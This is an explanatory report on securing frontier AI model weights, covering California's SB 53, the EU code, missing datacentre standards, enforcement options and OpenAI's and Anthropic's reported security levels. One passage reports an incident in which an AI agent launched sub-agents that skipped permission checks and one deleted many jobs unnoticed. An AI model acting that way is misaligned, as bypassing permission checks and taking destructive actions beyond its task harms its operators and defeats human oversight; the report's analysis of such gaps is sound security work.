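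California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum for that protection, so a developer can comply with a framework that openly excludes protection against state attackers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.1 per cent of a billion-dollar research budget.

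The two sets of rules also differ on reporting theft. Under the EU code, a developer should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, and counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a spy service had quietly copied its model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for new legislation, counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm results. Lawmakers should adopt that definition, because a report made only after a stolen model has injured somebody comes too late to be of much use.

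Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific security controls, which the company later called "overly rigid". Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies on a public roadmap and periodic risk reports, with provisions for outside review. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify such changes, but not to get the state's approval.

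### The missing standard

None of these rules specifies what an AI datacentre's firewalls, management networks or accelerators must do. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI datacentres. It recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. Governments could refer to the standard when buying services or licensing chip exports, and developers could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. IAPS also noted that foreign states often breach high-security government systems, so copying government rules would not be enough.

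The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST. It concluded that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that their authors did not have AI training in mind. It found several gaps besides the management plane:

- The standards assume that most of the traffic worth inspecting crosses the datacentre's boundary. In a training cluster, most of it passes between accelerators, on a fabric with no point where anyone could inspect it.
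- They give too little protection to checkpoints, the files that engineers save during training, even though each contains a portable copy of the model.
- Monitoring tools made for offices may not keep up with a cluster's traffic, and stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- They seldom require enough shielding against stray signals, except at classified sites.

Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and has added measures to protect model weights. The certificates are useful evidence about its office systems and general procedures, but much weaker evidence about whether an intruder on an accelerator server could take a checkpoint.

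The Foundation proposes an overlay, which is a set of NIST's existing controls with changes for accelerators. The SL5 draft is also an overlay on the NIST catalogue, and a mapping of Impact Level 6 onto it is planned. Using the NIST catalogue is sensible because classified systems already use it and some assessors know it. NIST's analysis of AI datacentres was still a draft in the summer of 2026, so developers have no finished official version to follow.

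### Who could enforce one

A standard also needs somebody to enforce it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, examined seven US compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health-care firms. Regimes left more gaps in security when their leadership, requirements, checks or penalties were weak. The study then compares four possible approaches for AI:

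| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law with a government regulator | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. Under the first, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, run its own break-in tests and be able to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues think it would have the best chance of stopping state attackers and would cost companies the most.

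Private rules can have more force than the study expects of an industry scheme for AI. Card networks can stop a shop from taking cards, which loses it most of its trade, and browser makers can reject a certificate authority, which bankrupts it. AI developers have no comparable gatekeeper. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply an insecure developer, but several of them have invested in these developers and would lose money by refusing.

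Another weakness of authorisation for federal sales is that a company can keep the government's copy of a model in an accredited cloud and its other copies elsewhere, as Claude's versions for classified work show. Authorisation would protect the weights only if it applied to every copy, including those that serve the public.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which put both companies at or just below SL3, relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. RAND's scale has no official assessors, and the published accounts leave out who carried out these assessments and whether they included a test attack. The rating is therefore much weaker evidence than an accreditation or an NRC inspection.

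Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). She thinks they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to improve, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should be required to do "a lot more".

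Anthropic's documents make the rating plausible. According to its February 2026 risk report, the protections around its strongest models are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. SL3 covers disgruntled employees, so Anthropic was aiming slightly below SL3 on insiders, however well its controls worked. The exclusion is also somewhat at odds with the EU code, which requires a developer's security goal to cover insiders.

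In its next report, published in August, Anthropic again treats these insiders and state attackers with novel zero-days as out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. It is unlikely to have tested its competitors' defences, so its admission about itself is more credible than its claim about other developers.

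Both reports list ten controls. These include the egress limits, two-party approval, program allowlists and hardware keys that Anthropic announced in 2025, as well as rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen token should not work on a thief's own computer. In the August version, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six, so outsiders can't tell where the gaps are.

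The August report also describes an employee who gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. No one was monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying weights deletes nothing, so a thief who exploited such a gap in monitoring might leave no sign. Anthropic later added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still did not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

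Rented machines are another weak point. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an outside critic's post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate spies, but the critic doubts that it could resist those who work for the companies that host its models. Confidential computing weakens this argument but doesn't refute it as long as the hardware can be physically attacked. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds providers whose security varies.

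Less is public about OpenAI. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* reported in July 2025, citing the Financial Times, that the company kept important technology on offline computers, controlled office access with fingerprint scans and limited which staff could discuss a new model. These measures would suit a company near SL3, but they don't show that OpenAI has reached it. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI responded to the December report by telling the newspaper that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

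Anthropic has set a higher target for the industry than either company reportedly meets. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed Anthropic's recommendation that frontier developers protect themselves against insiders, including the chief executive, and its reference to RAND's SL4.

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how far off that may be. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments, without the matching physical security, to measure how much strict isolation would slow its researchers. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, a step towards the kind of verification that Rinberg and colleagues proposed.

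Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, it says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. If both dates hold, its models will become much more attractive to foreign states several months before the improvements are due.
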